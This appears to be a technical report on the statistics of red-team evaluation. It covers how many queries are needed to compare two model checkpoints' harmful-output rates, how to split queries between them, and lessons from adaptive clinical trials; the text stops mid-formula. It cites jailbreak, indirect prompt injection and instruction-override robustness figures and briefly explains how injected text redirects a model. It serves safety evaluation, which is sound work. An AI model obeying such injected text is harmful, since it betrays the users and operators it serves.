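# Adaptive allocation of red-team queries between two model checkpoints, and exact tests against false claims of safety

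## Comparing the harmful-output rates of two checkpoints

Red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its failures. With a language model, the attacks are prompts, such as a request for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe red teaming as probing a model for harmful outputs, by hand or with automated methods, and then updating the model to avoid them. The developer then has two versions of the model and must ask whether the new one is any better.

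A checkpoint is a saved version of a model. Here, checkpoint A is the model before a round of safety training, and checkpoint B is the model after it. Laboratories routinely test such intermediate versions. Anthropic, for example, evaluates several checkpoints during training before it decides how risky the release version is. Comparing two checkpoints is hard because current models seldom give harmful answers and an evaluator can run only a limited number of queries.

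The evaluator starts with a pool of red-team prompts, a judge and a query budget. The judge is the person or classifier that labels each answer harmful or harmless. The query budget, n, is the total number of answers that the evaluator may generate and judge across both checkpoints. For each query the evaluator draws a prompt from the pool, sends it to A or to B, and records the judge's label. At the end the whole experiment fits into a table of four counts. Here is an invented one with n = 1,000:

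| Checkpoint | Harmful | Harmless | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| B | 5 | 495 | 500 |

B gave half as many harmful answers as A. A's harmful-output rate, p_A, is the probability that its answer to a query drawn from the pool is harmful, and p_B is the same probability for B. The table gives estimates of 2% for p_A and 1% for p_B, but the true rates could be fairly different.

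Each rate depends on the evaluation as well as the checkpoint. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists how the evaluator elicits answers, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol as factors that can change a harm rate even when the model stays the same. The choice of prompt pool can determine which checkpoint looks safer. For one set of jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote prompts designed to get past earlier GPT models. Two of those earlier models then refused less often than the new one, which OpenAI said was to be expected. So p_A and p_B have a clear meaning only once the evaluator has stated the pool and the judge, which must be the same for both checkpoints.

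### False claims and missed differences

The null hypothesis is that the two rates are equal, p_A = p_B. The developer would like to make the one-sided claim that B is safer, p_B < p_A. The p-value for this claim is the probability that two checkpoints with equal rates would produce a result at least as favourable to B as the one observed. The usual large-sample calculation gives about 0.10 for the table above. Counting gaps at least this large in either direction doubles the p-value to 0.19.

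Before the first query, the evaluator fixes a significance level, commonly 5%, and declares a difference only if the p-value is at or below it. A type I error is declaring a difference when the rates are equal, which here means falsely claiming that one checkpoint is safer. Power is the probability of declaring a difference when one exists. When the rates are equal, an evaluator using a two-sided test at 5% will falsely declare B safer about 2.5% of the time and A safer another 2.5%. If B is in fact worse than A, an evaluator using an ordinary test will declare B safer even less often, so equal rates are the case to guard against.

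Falsely declaring B safer is a worse mistake than missing a real improvement. An evaluator who misses an improvement loses time and perhaps runs another round of tests, but one who falsely declares B safer may expose users to a model whose safety training did nothing. Kaur turns this difference into a rule. Let L be the harm from deploying an unsafe model divided by the harm from an unnecessary delay. Releasing the model is then the better choice only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1 to L. If a regulator sets L at 100, those odds should be no higher than 1 to 100. The rule concerns the risk of a single model and requires prior odds, which a p-value does not use, so it does not imply a 5% level or any other. It does explain why evaluators should cap the rate of false claims first and then get as much power as the budget allows.

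A p-value above 0.05 does not show that the checkpoints have equal harmful-output rates. In the invented table, a 95% interval for A's rate minus B's runs from roughly −0.5 to +2.5 percentage points, so the data are compatible with B being slightly worse than A or much better. If the rows were swapped, so that B had ten harmful answers and A had five, the two-sided p-value would still be 0.19, and a developer could truthfully report that B shows no statistically significant regression. But if safety training had doubled the rate from 1% to 2%, a test with 500 queries per checkpoint would detect the increase only about 26% of the time.

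Real reports use this kind of wording. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra's regression on hateful image-and-text requests, relative to the older GPT-5.6 Sol, is not statistically significant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes election-integrity results slightly lower than its predecessor's but within the margin of error. Both statements may well be correct, but a reader would need to know how large a regression the test could have detected before concluding that there was none. In Kaur's simulations, common test sets often missed a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The change was detected only 22.6% of the time with the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, 18.7% of the time with the 400 prompts of HarmBench, and 59.3% of the time with the largest of the eight suites, which has 2,100 items.

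### The clinical trial as a model

Medical statisticians have studied the same table of four counts for decades, with patients in place of queries. The two problems are similar enough that most of the methods in this report come from medical statistics.

| Clinical trial | Comparison of checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Patient | Query |
| Treatment arm | Checkpoint |
| Outcome, such as relapse or no relapse | Answer judged harmful or harmless |
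| Assessor of outcomes | Judge |
| Number of patients | Query budget n |

Some red-teaming studies already resemble blinded drug trials. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers, assigned them to models at random, and did not tell them which model they were attacking. This stops attackers from trying harder against a model with a reputation for safety. Random allocation does not have to be equal. Of the study's 38,961 attacks, 17,739 went to one large model with a simple safety prompt and 1,273 to a model of the same size with a different safeguard, because the researchers needed the first model's answers as training data. The attackers rated their own success on a scale from 0 to 4, but a comparison of harmful-output rates needs a yes-or-no result for each attack.

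Comparing two checkpoints differs from running a clinical trial in a few ways, mostly to the evaluator's advantage. In a trial, every patient sent to the inferior arm may suffer for it. This is a large part of the case for response-adaptive randomisation, in which the allocation probabilities shift as outcomes come in. The only harm from sending a query to the more harmful checkpoint is the strain on people who have to read the answer, which Ganguli and colleagues warned their crowdworkers about. An evaluator therefore needs a statistical reason to depart from an equal split.

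Unlike a patient, a prompt can also go to both checkpoints, or to the same one many times. This allows designs that most clinical trials cannot use, though repeated answers to one prompt are not independent evidence. Answers also arrive in seconds, so an evaluator with an automated judge can look at every result before choosing where to send the next query. A trial of a slow-acting drug may have to allocate most of its patients before the first outcomes are known.

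### How many queries an equal split needs

Suppose the evaluator sends m queries to each checkpoint, so that n = 2m. The observed rate for A varies from one experiment to the next with variance p_A(1 − p_A)/m, and likewise for B. If the queries are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two, and its square root is the standard error. A two-sided test at 5% declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar in 80% of experiments, the true gap has to sit a further 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting the true gap equal to the total of 2.80 standard errors and solving for m gives

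m = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

The first factor is 7.85. For p_A = 2% and p_B = 1%, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0099 = 0.0295 and the squared gap is 0.0001, so m is about 2,300.

| p_A | p_B | Queries per checkpoint | Total budget n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 | about 4,600 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,670 | about 9,340 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | about 23,500 | about 47,000 |

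Kaur also gets 4,670 for the middle row, and gives 3,679 for a one-sided test at 5%. The second figure is about a fifth lower, but using that test raises the chance of falsely concluding that B is safer from 2.5% to 5%.

In every row of the table, B's harmful-output rate is half of A's, and the evaluator should expect about 70 harmful answers, some 47 from A and 23 from B. When harm is rare, these answers provide nearly all the information. If harm is ten times rarer, collecting the same 70 takes ten times as many queries. Smaller improvements take even more queries to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% takes about 10,800 queries per checkpoint, more than four times as many as a fall from 2% to 1%.

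These are planning figures. They rest on a large-sample approximation, and they take the judge's labels at face value.

### Rates in recent system cards

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes alongside a new model. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answered without facilitating the harm. The prompts are single messages covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Subtracting the harmless response rate from 100% gives the harmful-output rates below, shown with Anthropic's margins. The first column is for the bare model, accessed through the programming interface (API), and the second is for the model with the system prompt used on the consumer site claude.ai.

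| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% ± 0.73 | 0.47% ± 0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% ± 0.21 | 0.46% ± 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% ± 0.16 | 1.46% ± 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% ± 0.15 | 0.80% ± 0.07 |

The same arithmetic applies to these released models, although they are not checkpoints from a single training run. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on claude.ai are close to the case of 2% against 1%, so by the formula an evaluator would need about 4,000 queries to each to tell them apart with 80% power. For the two Fable models on the API, about 1,200 each would be enough. On claude.ai, the two Fable models differ by a hundredth of a percentage point, and if that were the true gap, confirming it would take over seven million queries per model. That is not worth attempting, and it is more useful to work out how large a difference the data can rule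 out.

The measured rate depends on the system prompt and the grading as well as the model. Fable 5.1's rate falls from 5.33% to 0.47% when the claude.ai system prompt is in place, a far bigger change than any difference between models in either column. An evaluator who tested A with a system prompt and B without one would mostly be measuring the prompt's effect. Anthropic also says that it grades conservatively on purpose, and that many of the flagged answers about illegal drugs actively discouraged their use but still included procedural detail. A more lenient judge would have produced lower rates from the same answers.

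The same card reports a harmful-output rate of 0.10% ± 0.15 for Fable 5.1 on child-safety requests through the API. That interval includes negative values, which are impossible for a rate. Symmetric margins like this come from large-sample approximations, which exact tests avoid. The approximations are less accurate when there are few harmful answers, as is expected at such low rates.

OpenAI's figures span an even wider range. On indirect prompt injection, where text planted in a web page or document tries to redirect the model, robustness rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Detecting this difference takes only about 240 queries per model. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The formula gives about two dozen queries per model for this comparison, which is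 too few for its approximation to be reliable, though the number needed is clearly small. On tests in which users try to override higher-priority instructions, Astra's robustness is 99.99%. Showing that a later checkpoint had halved the remaining 0.01% failure rate would take about 470,000 queries per model.

Actual budgets fall in the middle of this range. Among the outside firms that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts, some of them automated. Either budget would cover the 4,600 queries needed to distinguish 2% from 1%, but only about a seventh of the 47,000 needed to distinguish 0.2% from 0.1%. Full automation allows more queries. OpenAI compared Astra with Sol on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, though even that is only slightly more than a twentieth of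 the number needed to detect the halving of a 0.01% rate.

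## Response-adaptive randomisation in clinical trials

Most trialists fix the allocation probabilities before the first patient arrives, usually at one half for each arm. In response-adaptive randomisation, the probabilities change with the outcomes so far. Thompson proposed this in 1933, and statisticians still disagree about whether it is a good idea. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020) review the debate in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* without taking a side.

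A two-arm trial with a yes-or-no outcome runs like this:

1. The trialists allocate an initial batch of patients equally. This stage is the burn-in.
2. They record whether each treatment succeeded or failed.
3. They put all the results so far into a formula chosen in advance, which gives the probability that the next patient will receive treatment B.
4. They draw the next patient's treatment with that probability, wait for the outcome, and return to step 3.

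Many trials update the allocation probabilities after each group of patients rather than after each patient. Either way, some outcomes must be known while the trial is still recruiting.

The burn-in is needed because early estimates are poor. After three patients per arm, one unlucky death can make the better treatment look much worse, and an adaptive rule would then assign fewer patients to it. A longer burn-in reduces that risk but leaves fewer patients to benefit from adaptation. Tang, Baas and colleagues (2025), in *A burn-in(g) question*, found that trialists consistently fail to explain their choice of length. Earlier advice was 20 to 30 patients per arm, which Tang and colleagues think may be too broad. For exploratory two-arm trials with a Bayesian rule, they suggest a burn-in of half the total sample, split equally between the arms.

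### Randomised and deterministic rules

In *Exact statistical analysis for response-adaptive clinical trials*, Baas, Jacko and Villar (2024) call an adaptive rule randomised if each treatment has some chance of going to the next patient, whatever has happened so far, and deterministic if any possible history makes the next allocation certain. By this definition, a rule that lets trialists pause or drop an arm is deterministic even if every other allocation is random.

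In clinical trials, predictable allocation is a problem because a doctor who can guess the next treatment may hold back a patient or hurry one in, which makes the two groups incomparable. An automated script that draws prompts from a pool doesn't adjust its selection in this way, but human red-teamers might if they knew which checkpoint they were about to attack.

### Play-the-winner

The simplest deterministic rule is play-the-winner, which Robbins proposed in 1952 and Zelen took up in 1969. The next patient gets the same treatment after a success and the other treatment after a failure.

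For checkpoints, the rule counts a harmless answer as a success, so the tester queries one checkpoint until it gives a harmful answer and then switches to the other. If the harmful-output rates are p_A = 2% for A and p_B = 1% for B, a run on A lasts 50 queries on average and a run on B lasts 100, so B gets about two thirds of the queries. In general, B's long-run share is p_A / (p_A + p_B).

Wei and Durham used an urn to make the rule random in 1978. The urn starts with the same number of balls for each treatment. For each patient, the trialists draw a ball, assign the treatment it represents and put the ball back. If the treatment succeeds, they add a ball for that treatment, and if it fails, they add one for the other. The share of balls for the better treatment tends to grow, but either treatment can always be drawn.

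The long-run share is the same as under the deterministic rule, but the allocation can take a very long time to reach it when successes are common. Robertson and colleagues note that the urn behaves differently once the two success rates add up to more than 1.5, and for two checkpoints that answer harmlessly 98% and 99% of the time, the sum is 1.97. If neither checkpoint ever gives a harmful answer, an urn that starts with one ball of each kind produces every possible split with equal probability, so a 90:10 split is as likely as a 50:50 one. This rule is therefore poorly suited to comparing two fairly safe checkpoints, at least if harmless answers count as successes.

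### The ECMO trial of 1985

The urn's first use in medicine did lasting damage to the method's reputation. In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which passes blood through an artificial lung outside the body, on newborns whose lungs were failing. The babies met criteria that implied at least an 80% risk of death on conventional care. The researchers expected most babies to live with ECMO and most to die without it, so they wanted a randomised trial that would withhold it from as few babies as possible.

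The urn started with one ball for each treatment. The first baby was assigned ECMO and survived, so the trialists added an ECMO ball, making the odds 2:1 in favour of ECMO. The second baby was assigned conventional care and died, so they added another ECMO ball, making the odds 3:1. Every later draw was ECMO, and all of those babies survived. The trialists had agreed to stop drawing once they had added ten balls of one kind, and to use only that treatment from then on. They reached ten with the tenth baby, and then gave ECMO to two more. In total, eleven babies received ECMO and all survived, while the one baby who received conventional care died.

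Such a lopsided split was fairly likely under this design. If every ECMO baby lives and every other baby dies, each outcome adds an ECMO ball, and in 36% of such trials at most one of the first ten babies would receive conventional care. Bartlett and colleagues later wrote that they should have started with two or three balls of each kind. Starting with three of each would have cut that probability to 13%.

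The trialists also wrote that the study "proves that ECMO improves survival". Yet the randomised comparison rests on one death. If they had fixed an 11-to-1 split in advance and one of the twelve babies was going to die on either treatment, chance alone would put that baby in the conventional group one time in twelve. The stronger evidence came from the hospital's history, since over 90% of babies who met these criteria before 1981 had died. But a randomised trial was hardly needed if that history was convincing, and this one had only one control patient to offer readers who doubted it.

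The consent procedure also caused trouble. The doctors asked for consent only after randomisation, and only from parents whose baby was assigned to ECMO, because they reasoned that conventional care needed no special permission.

A second trial followed at Boston Children's Hospital in 1989. According to *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*, 28 of 29 babies survived on ECMO and six of ten on conventional care. The patients may have differed from those in Michigan, but six survivors out of ten show how little could be learned about conventional care from the one baby who received it there. Robertson and colleagues say that the Boston trial used fixed randomisation, while *Pediatric ECMO Research* lists both trials as adaptive and says that both led to disputes over randomisation and consent. Equal randomisation throughout would be very unlikely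 to produce a 29-to-10 split.

Doctors were still disagreeing about the evidence when British hospitals ran the *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996). A later Cochrane review compared four trials and found higher survival with ECMO in each. But Robertson and colleagues say that, largely because of the ECMO controversy, trialists made little use of response-adaptive randomisation for the next 20 years. One exception was a 1994 trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, which used the same urn but began with a burn-in to make sure there were enough control patients.

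### Bayesian randomisation

Under Thompson's own rule, the trialists compute the probability, given the results so far, that treatment B has the higher success rate, and give B to the next patient with that probability.

The calculation usually starts by assuming that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s successes and f failures on a treatment, its success rate then follows a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution, which narrows around the observed rate as results accumulate. The posterior probability that B is better, P, is the probability that a value drawn from B's distribution exceeds one drawn from A's.

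Thompson's rule can swing violently on little data, so in 2007 Thall and Wathen added an exponent c to temper it:

probability that the next patient receives B = P^c / (P^c + (1 − P)^c)

The formula raises the odds in favour of B to the power c. Setting c = 1 gives Thompson's rule, and c = 0 gives equal randomisation. Thall and Wathen suggested c = 1/2, or c = i/(2n) for the i-th of n patients, which rises from near 0 to 1/2 over the trial.

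Here is how the probability moves over the first four patients of an invented trial:

| Latest outcome | Probability of B next, c = 1 | Probability of B next, c = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 50% |
| Success on B | 67% | 59% |
| Failure on A | 83% | 69% |
| Success on B | 90% | 75% |
| Failure on B | 80% | 67% |

After one success on B and one failure on A, Thompson's rule gives odds of 5:1 for B, compared with 3:1 from the urn in the ECMO trial. The rising exponent keeps early allocation much closer to equal. In a trial of 200 patients, it would give the fifth patient a 50.4% chance of receiving B when Thompson's rule gives 80%.

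The rule is also unstable when failures are rare, as they are with most checkpoints. Suppose A and B have each answered 50 queries and the only harmful answer came from A. With c = 1, that one answer makes the rule send the next query to B with probability 75%.

Thompson's rule is very popular in machine learning, where it is called Thompson sampling. Trialists have used versions of it in the cancer trials BATTLE and I-SPY 2 and in REMAP-CAP, a pneumonia trial later adapted for COVID-19. All three trials compared several treatments.

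### The ARREST trial

The ARREST trial at the University of Minnesota had just two arms. It tested ECMO again, this time in adults whose hearts had stopped outside hospital and had not responded to three shocks. On arrival at hospital, patients received either early ECMO or standard advanced life support, and the outcome was survival to discharge.

The designers planned to enrol up to 150 patients in groups of 30. The first group was a burn-in with a 1:1 split. After each group, the trialists would compute the posterior probability that ECMO was better and use it as the allocation probability for the next group, without exceeding 3:1 in either direction. If the probability in favour of either treatment reached 0.986, the monitoring board had to recommend whether to stop. Assuming survival of 37% with ECMO and 12% without, the designers expected to need 77 patients on average, 52 of them on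 ECMO.

The ECMO trial needed 30 patients. Six of 14 ECMO patients survived to discharge, compared with one of 15 on standard treatment, and one further ECMO patient had withdrawn. The posterior probability that ECMO was better was 0.9861, and the trial ended in June 2020 on the unanimous recommendation of its monitoring board.

One of the best-known response-adaptive trials of recent years never adapted its allocation, because every patient entered during the burn-in. The saving came entirely from the stopping rule, which was only narrowly met. If the patient who withdrew had counted as a death, the probability would have been 0.981 and the trial would have continued, with three in four of the next group assigned to ECMO.

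INCEPTION, a later Dutch trial at ten centres, found no significant benefit. *Extracorporeal cardiopulmonary resuscitation for refractory cardiac arrest* attributes the discrepancy mainly to the difference between one experienced centre and many less experienced ones. That may be right, but a trial that stops at the first striking result also tends to overstate the effect.

### Fewer patients on the worse arm

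The main argument for adapting is that fewer patients in the trial get the worse treatment. Robertson and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials for each of several rules. In one set, 200 patients were split between treatments with success rates of 25% and 35%:

| Rule | Average surplus of patients on the better arm | Chance of over 20 more patients on the worse arm | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
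| Equal, a coin toss for each patient | 0 | 6.9% | 60 |
| Equal, balanced in blocks | 0 | 0% | 60 |
| Urn | 14 | 1.1% | 61 |
| Bayesian, c = i/(2n) | 50 | 3.8% | 63 |
| Bayesian, c = 1/2 | 74 | 8.5% | 64 |
| Bayesian, c = 1 | 95 | 13.7% | 65 |

An equal split would produce 60 successes, and giving everyone the better treatment would produce 70. Thompson's rule falls halfway between them, but its allocation varies widely from trial to trial. The middle 95% of its trials ranged from 182 more patients on the worse treatment to 190 more on the better one.

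Thall and colleagues made this their main complaint in 2015 and 2016. In their simulations of 200-patient trials, Thompson's rule had up to a 43% chance of putting over 20 more patients on the worse arm than on the better one. Robertson and colleagues reply that the problem belongs to particular rules, since it hardly affects the urn, and that it shrinks as the trial or the true difference grows. The 20 patients in the table are 10% of a 200-patient trial. With 654 patients, enough for 80% power under an equal split, Thompson's rule gives the worse arm a surplus of over 10%, or more than 65 patients, only 4.2% of the time. Robertson and colleagues add that the worse arm is most likely to get more patients when the treatments are nearly equal, which is also when this does patients the least harm.

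That last reply is weaker for checkpoints, because a bad split leaves too few answers for estimating one of the two rates, even when the rates are close.

### Power

Korn and Freidlin's 2011 simulation study, *Outcome-adaptive randomization: Is it useful?*, concluded that the method's benefit to patients was modest at best. The only adaptive rule they tested was Thall and Wathen's, which they compared with fixed 1:1 and 2:1 splits. Berry defended the method in an accompanying editorial and argued that its greatest potential lay in trials with many arms. Zhu, Rosenberger and Hu also wrote a reply but missed the journal's four-week deadline for letters. It appeared in Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), *A historical note*.

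Their point is that a fair comparison holds power fixed. An adaptive rule may look kind to patients in a trial of a given size, but if it needs a larger trial to reach 80% power, the extra patients bring extra failures. With success rates of 20% and 35%, they found:

| Allocation | Patients for 80% power | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1:1 | 219 | 159 |
| Fixed 2:1 in favour of the better arm | 240 | 168 |
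| Thall and Wathen | 218 | 152 |
| Hu and Zhang | 210 | 150 |

Hu and Zhang's rule steers the trial towards a target split defined in advance by a formula based on the two success rates. Here it needs nine fewer patients than 1:1 allocation and results in nine fewer failures. The fixed 2:1 split puts twice as many patients on the better arm as on the other, but ends with more failures than equal allocation because it needs a much larger trial.

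These savings are small, about 4% of the patients, and depend on a standard large-sample test. In an afterword to the letter, Villar criticises Korn and Freidlin for relying on such a test without reporting its type I error rate, which the letter's own table also omits. Villar also points out that the most powerful split for yes-or-no outcomes is Neyman allocation, which is not generally equal and sometimes puts more patients on the worse arm.

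Robertson and colleagues agree with the critics that helping the patients in a two-arm trial usually conflicts with learning the most from it, and that adaptive designs have more room to do both when there are several arms. Adaptive allocation is therefore less promising for comparing two checkpoints than for comparing several.

### Time trends

Patients who enrol late in a trial may be healthier or sicker than those who enrolled early. If patients are assigned to the two arms in a constant ratio, this drift affects both arms alike. If the ratio also changes during the trial, one arm receives more of the late patients, and the drift can be mistaken for a treatment effect. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017), in *Response-adaptive designs for binary responses*, treat this as a major criticism of the method. Robertson and colleagues report that the problem depends heavily on the allocation rule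 and is slight for rules that stay near an equal split.

### The ethical dispute

Supporters of response-adaptive randomisation find it hard to justify tossing a fair coin for the fortieth patient when the first 39 results favour one treatment. Opponents cite the principle of equipoise, which says that doctors may randomise patients only while it is uncertain which treatment is better. On this view, investigators who move to 3:1 allocation have shown that they prefer one treatment, and they are knowingly giving patients in the other arm the one they think is worse.

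Robertson and colleagues think this objection misreads the principle of equipoise. In Freedman's 1987 version, equipoise means honest disagreement among expert clinicians. Clinicians can disagree without splitting evenly, so an allocation probability of 75% is compatible with equipoise.

The case for adaptive allocation depends on who stands to benefit from the trial. For a common illness, nearly all the patients affected by the result are outside the trial, so a clear answer matters more than the treatment of those enrolled. For a rare childhood cancer, the trial may include a large share of all the patients there will be, so treating them well matters much more. The paper on the fluoxetine trial describes adaptive allocation as a middle ground between the interests of enrolled and future patients, and therefore "subject to attack from either side".

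Criticism of response-adaptive randomisation continues. In 2020, Thall advised anyone offered the method to "Just Say No", and Proschan and Evans wrote that its problems more than offset any benefit. Both criticisms were about trials with patients, but an evaluator has no patients to protect, so the rules that send the most patients to the better arm, including Thompson's, are the hardest to justify for checkpoints.

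### What regulators say

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on adaptive designs in 2019. According to Baas and colleagues, the FDA encourages trialists to consider a range of designs, including response-adaptive ones, and sets out the main arguments and controversies, but does not recommend response-adaptive designs for every trial. Baas and colleagues add that reviewers tend to examine adaptive proposals more closely than conventional ones, partly because they worry about inflated type I error rates. In June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common technical standards, released E20, a draft guideline on adaptive designs, for public consultation.

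The FDA guidance also covers the use of simulation to check a design's error rates, and the agency approved a plan that relied on this for ARREST. The trialists simulated 10,000 trials in which both groups had a survival rate of 12%, and chose the 0.986 threshold so that about 5% of those trials would falsely declare a difference. But they set the threshold using that one survival rate, and the simulations gave no guarantee about the error rate at any other.

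## Which checkpoint should receive more queries

Statisticians first developed response-adaptive designs to give more patients the treatment that seemed better, as Zhang recounts in *Response-adaptive randomization* (2014). A common objection to designs that aim for maximum power is that more than half the participants may get the inferior treatment, which Baas, Pin and colleagues (2025) describe as an obstacle in *A Computational Method for Type I Error Rate Control*. Red-teaming has no patients, so neither the original purpose nor this objection applies, and an evaluator can send most of the queries to the worse checkpoint if doing so is useful.

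### The aims that remain

An evaluator still has four reasons to prefer one split over another, and they pull in different directions:

| Aim | Checkpoint that should get more queries |
|---|---|
| Measure the difference precisely | The one whose rate is nearer to one half, which is usually the less safe one |
| Find failures to repair | The one the developer will go on training |
| Spare human reviewers | The safer one |
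| Save money | The one that is cheaper to query |

The right split for repair depends on the developer's plans. If A gives harmful answers 2% of the time and B 1%, A yields twice as many examples per query, which helps a developer who wants data for training a filter. But if B is the version due for release, the developer needs B's own failures, and finding 20 of them takes about 2,000 queries to B. The developer can run that search separately from the comparison, with its own budget and prompts picked for the purpose, and decide how to split the comparison's queries on other grounds.

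### Neyman allocation

Suppose the evaluator sends n_A queries to A and n_B to B. Let σ_A = √(p_A(1 − p_A)) be the standard deviation of a single yes-or-no outcome from A, and σ_B the same for B. The variance of the estimated difference between the rates is

V = σ_A²/n_A + σ_B²/n_B

Moving one query from B to A lowers the first term by about σ_A²/n_A² and raises the second by about σ_B²/n_B². It pays to keep moving queries until these two amounts are equal, which happens when

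n_A / n_B = σ_A / σ_B

This is Neyman allocation, named after Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper. *Revisiting Optimal Proportions for Binary Responses* (Pin, Villar and Rosenberger, 2025) also credits Tschuprow, who published in 1923. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so the checkpoint whose harmful-output rate is closer to one half gets more queries. This is the less safe checkpoint when both rates are below one half, and the safer one when both are above it, as they might be under a very strong attack.

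With the Neyman split, V equals (σ_A + σ_B)²/n. With an equal split it is 2(σ_A² + σ_B²)/n. The share of queries that Neyman allocation saves at the same precision is therefore

saving = (σ_A − σ_B)² / (2(σ_A² + σ_B²))

The last column below uses the large-sample budget for 80% power in a two-sided test at 5%.

| p_A | p_B | Neyman split, A/B | Saving | Queries saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 58/42 | 3% | about 130 of 4,600 |
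| 5% | 1% | 69/31 | 12% | about 70 of 560 |
| 10% | 1% | 75/25 | 20% | about 40 of 190 |

The percentage of queries saved is largest when the test already needs few queries. When harm is rare, the saving depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two checkpoints' harm rates. It is about 3% when the rate halves, whether from 2% to 1% or from 0.2% to 0.1%, and about 10% when the rate falls to a quarter.

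The saving cannot exceed 50%, because the numerator, (σ_A − σ_B)² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2σ_Aσ_B, is at most σ_A² + σ_B², and the denominator is twice that sum. The saving reaches 50% only if one checkpoint never gives a harmful answer or always does. With OpenAI's failure rates for indirect prompt injection, 3.77% and 0.21%, the Neyman split would be 81/19 and the saving 27%. But the new model would then receive fewer than 70 queries and would probably not fail once, so a large-sample formula is unreliable in that case.

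A skewed split is also risky, because the evaluator has to guess which checkpoint is worse. If the evaluator assumes that safety training helped, the split makes a regression harder to detect, and a regression is the most important result for a safety test to catch. Suppose the evaluator expects training to have cut the rate from 2% to 1% and gives A 58% of the queries. If the rate instead rose from 1% to 2%, detecting the rise takes 9% more queries than with an equal split. For a change between 10% and 1%, a correct guess reduces the number of queries needed by 20%, while a wrong one increases it by 87%.

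Rules designed for clinical trials do even worse, because by design they send more queries to the safer checkpoint. If the rates are 2% for A and 1% for B, play-the-winner sends two-thirds of the queries to B and needs 25% more queries than an equal split for the same precision. If A's rate is 10% instead, it sends ten elevenths to B and needs five times as many queries as an equal split.

### Unequal prices and human reviewers

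Two checkpoints of one model usually cost the same per word, but a refusal is shorter than a full set of instructions, and an evaluator may also want to compare a checkpoint with a more expensive model. Let a query to A cost c_A and a query to B cost c_B. The evaluator should now equalise what the last unit of money buys on each side, σ_A²/(c_A n_A²) and σ_B²/(c_B n_B²), and the best split becomes

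n_A / n_B = (σ_A / σ_B) × √(c_B / c_A)

The best split depends on prices only through their square roots. When A's rate is 2% and B's is 1%, an equal split is best if A costs about twice as much per query as B. If A costs four times as much, the best split gives 41% of queries to A and 59% to B, which costs 2.4% less than an equal split. Ignoring the prices and using 58/42 would then cost 7% more than an equal split.

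*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) also includes prices in the allocation, using each model's published API price. Its method is designed to find a good model among several candidates rather than to measure the difference between two.

Human review makes harmful answers more expensive than harmless ones. Suppose an automated judge screens every answer and a person checks each one it flags as harmful, with a query costing 1 unit and a check costing 100. If 2% of A's answers and 1% of B's are harmful, and the judge flags exactly those answers, the average cost per query is 3 units for A and 2 for B. The best split of queries between A and B then moves from 58/42 to 53/47.

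If only the harmful answers count as a cost, the result is the allocation that Rosenberger and colleagues proposed in 2001. They asked which split gives the fewest expected treatment failures in a trial while keeping V, and with it the approximate power, at a fixed level. Setting each price equal to the harmful-output rate gives their answer:

n_A / n_B = √(1 − p_A) / √(1 − p_B)

The failure-limiting rule splits patients or queries in proportion to the square roots of the success rates. The split can be quite uneven when most patients fail. With success rates of 10% and 40%, two thirds of the patients get the better treatment. Checkpoints rarely fail, so their split is nearly even. It is 49.9/50.1 for failure rates of 2% and 1%, and 48.8/51.2 for 10% and 1%. Pin and colleagues also found a nearly even split when they re-simulated CALISTO, a trial of a drug for inflamed leg veins in which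 5.9% of patients failed on placebo and 0.9% on the drug. The rule gave the drug to 50.7% of patients on average.

An evaluator who wants to protect reviewers can therefore split the queries equally with almost no loss of efficiency. When the checkpoints give harmful answers to 2% and 1% of queries, the Neyman split saves about 130 queries and adds about two harmful answers to the 70 that an equal split produces. The amount of harmful material reviewers must read depends much more on the precision the evaluator wants than on how the queries are split.

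### Aiming at a split that depends on unknown rates

Neyman allocation requires the two rates that the evaluator is trying to estimate. The usual solution is to estimate them as results arrive, recompute the target split and allocate queries to move towards it. The doubly adaptive biased coin, which Eisele introduced in 1994, does this. Hu and Zhang published the common version in 2004, and it did best in Zhu and colleagues' comparison.

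Let r be the current estimate of the share that A should have, and x the share that A has had so far. In the notation of Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Doubly Adaptive Biased Coin Designs for Multiple Treatments*, reduced to two checkpoints, the next query goes to A with probability

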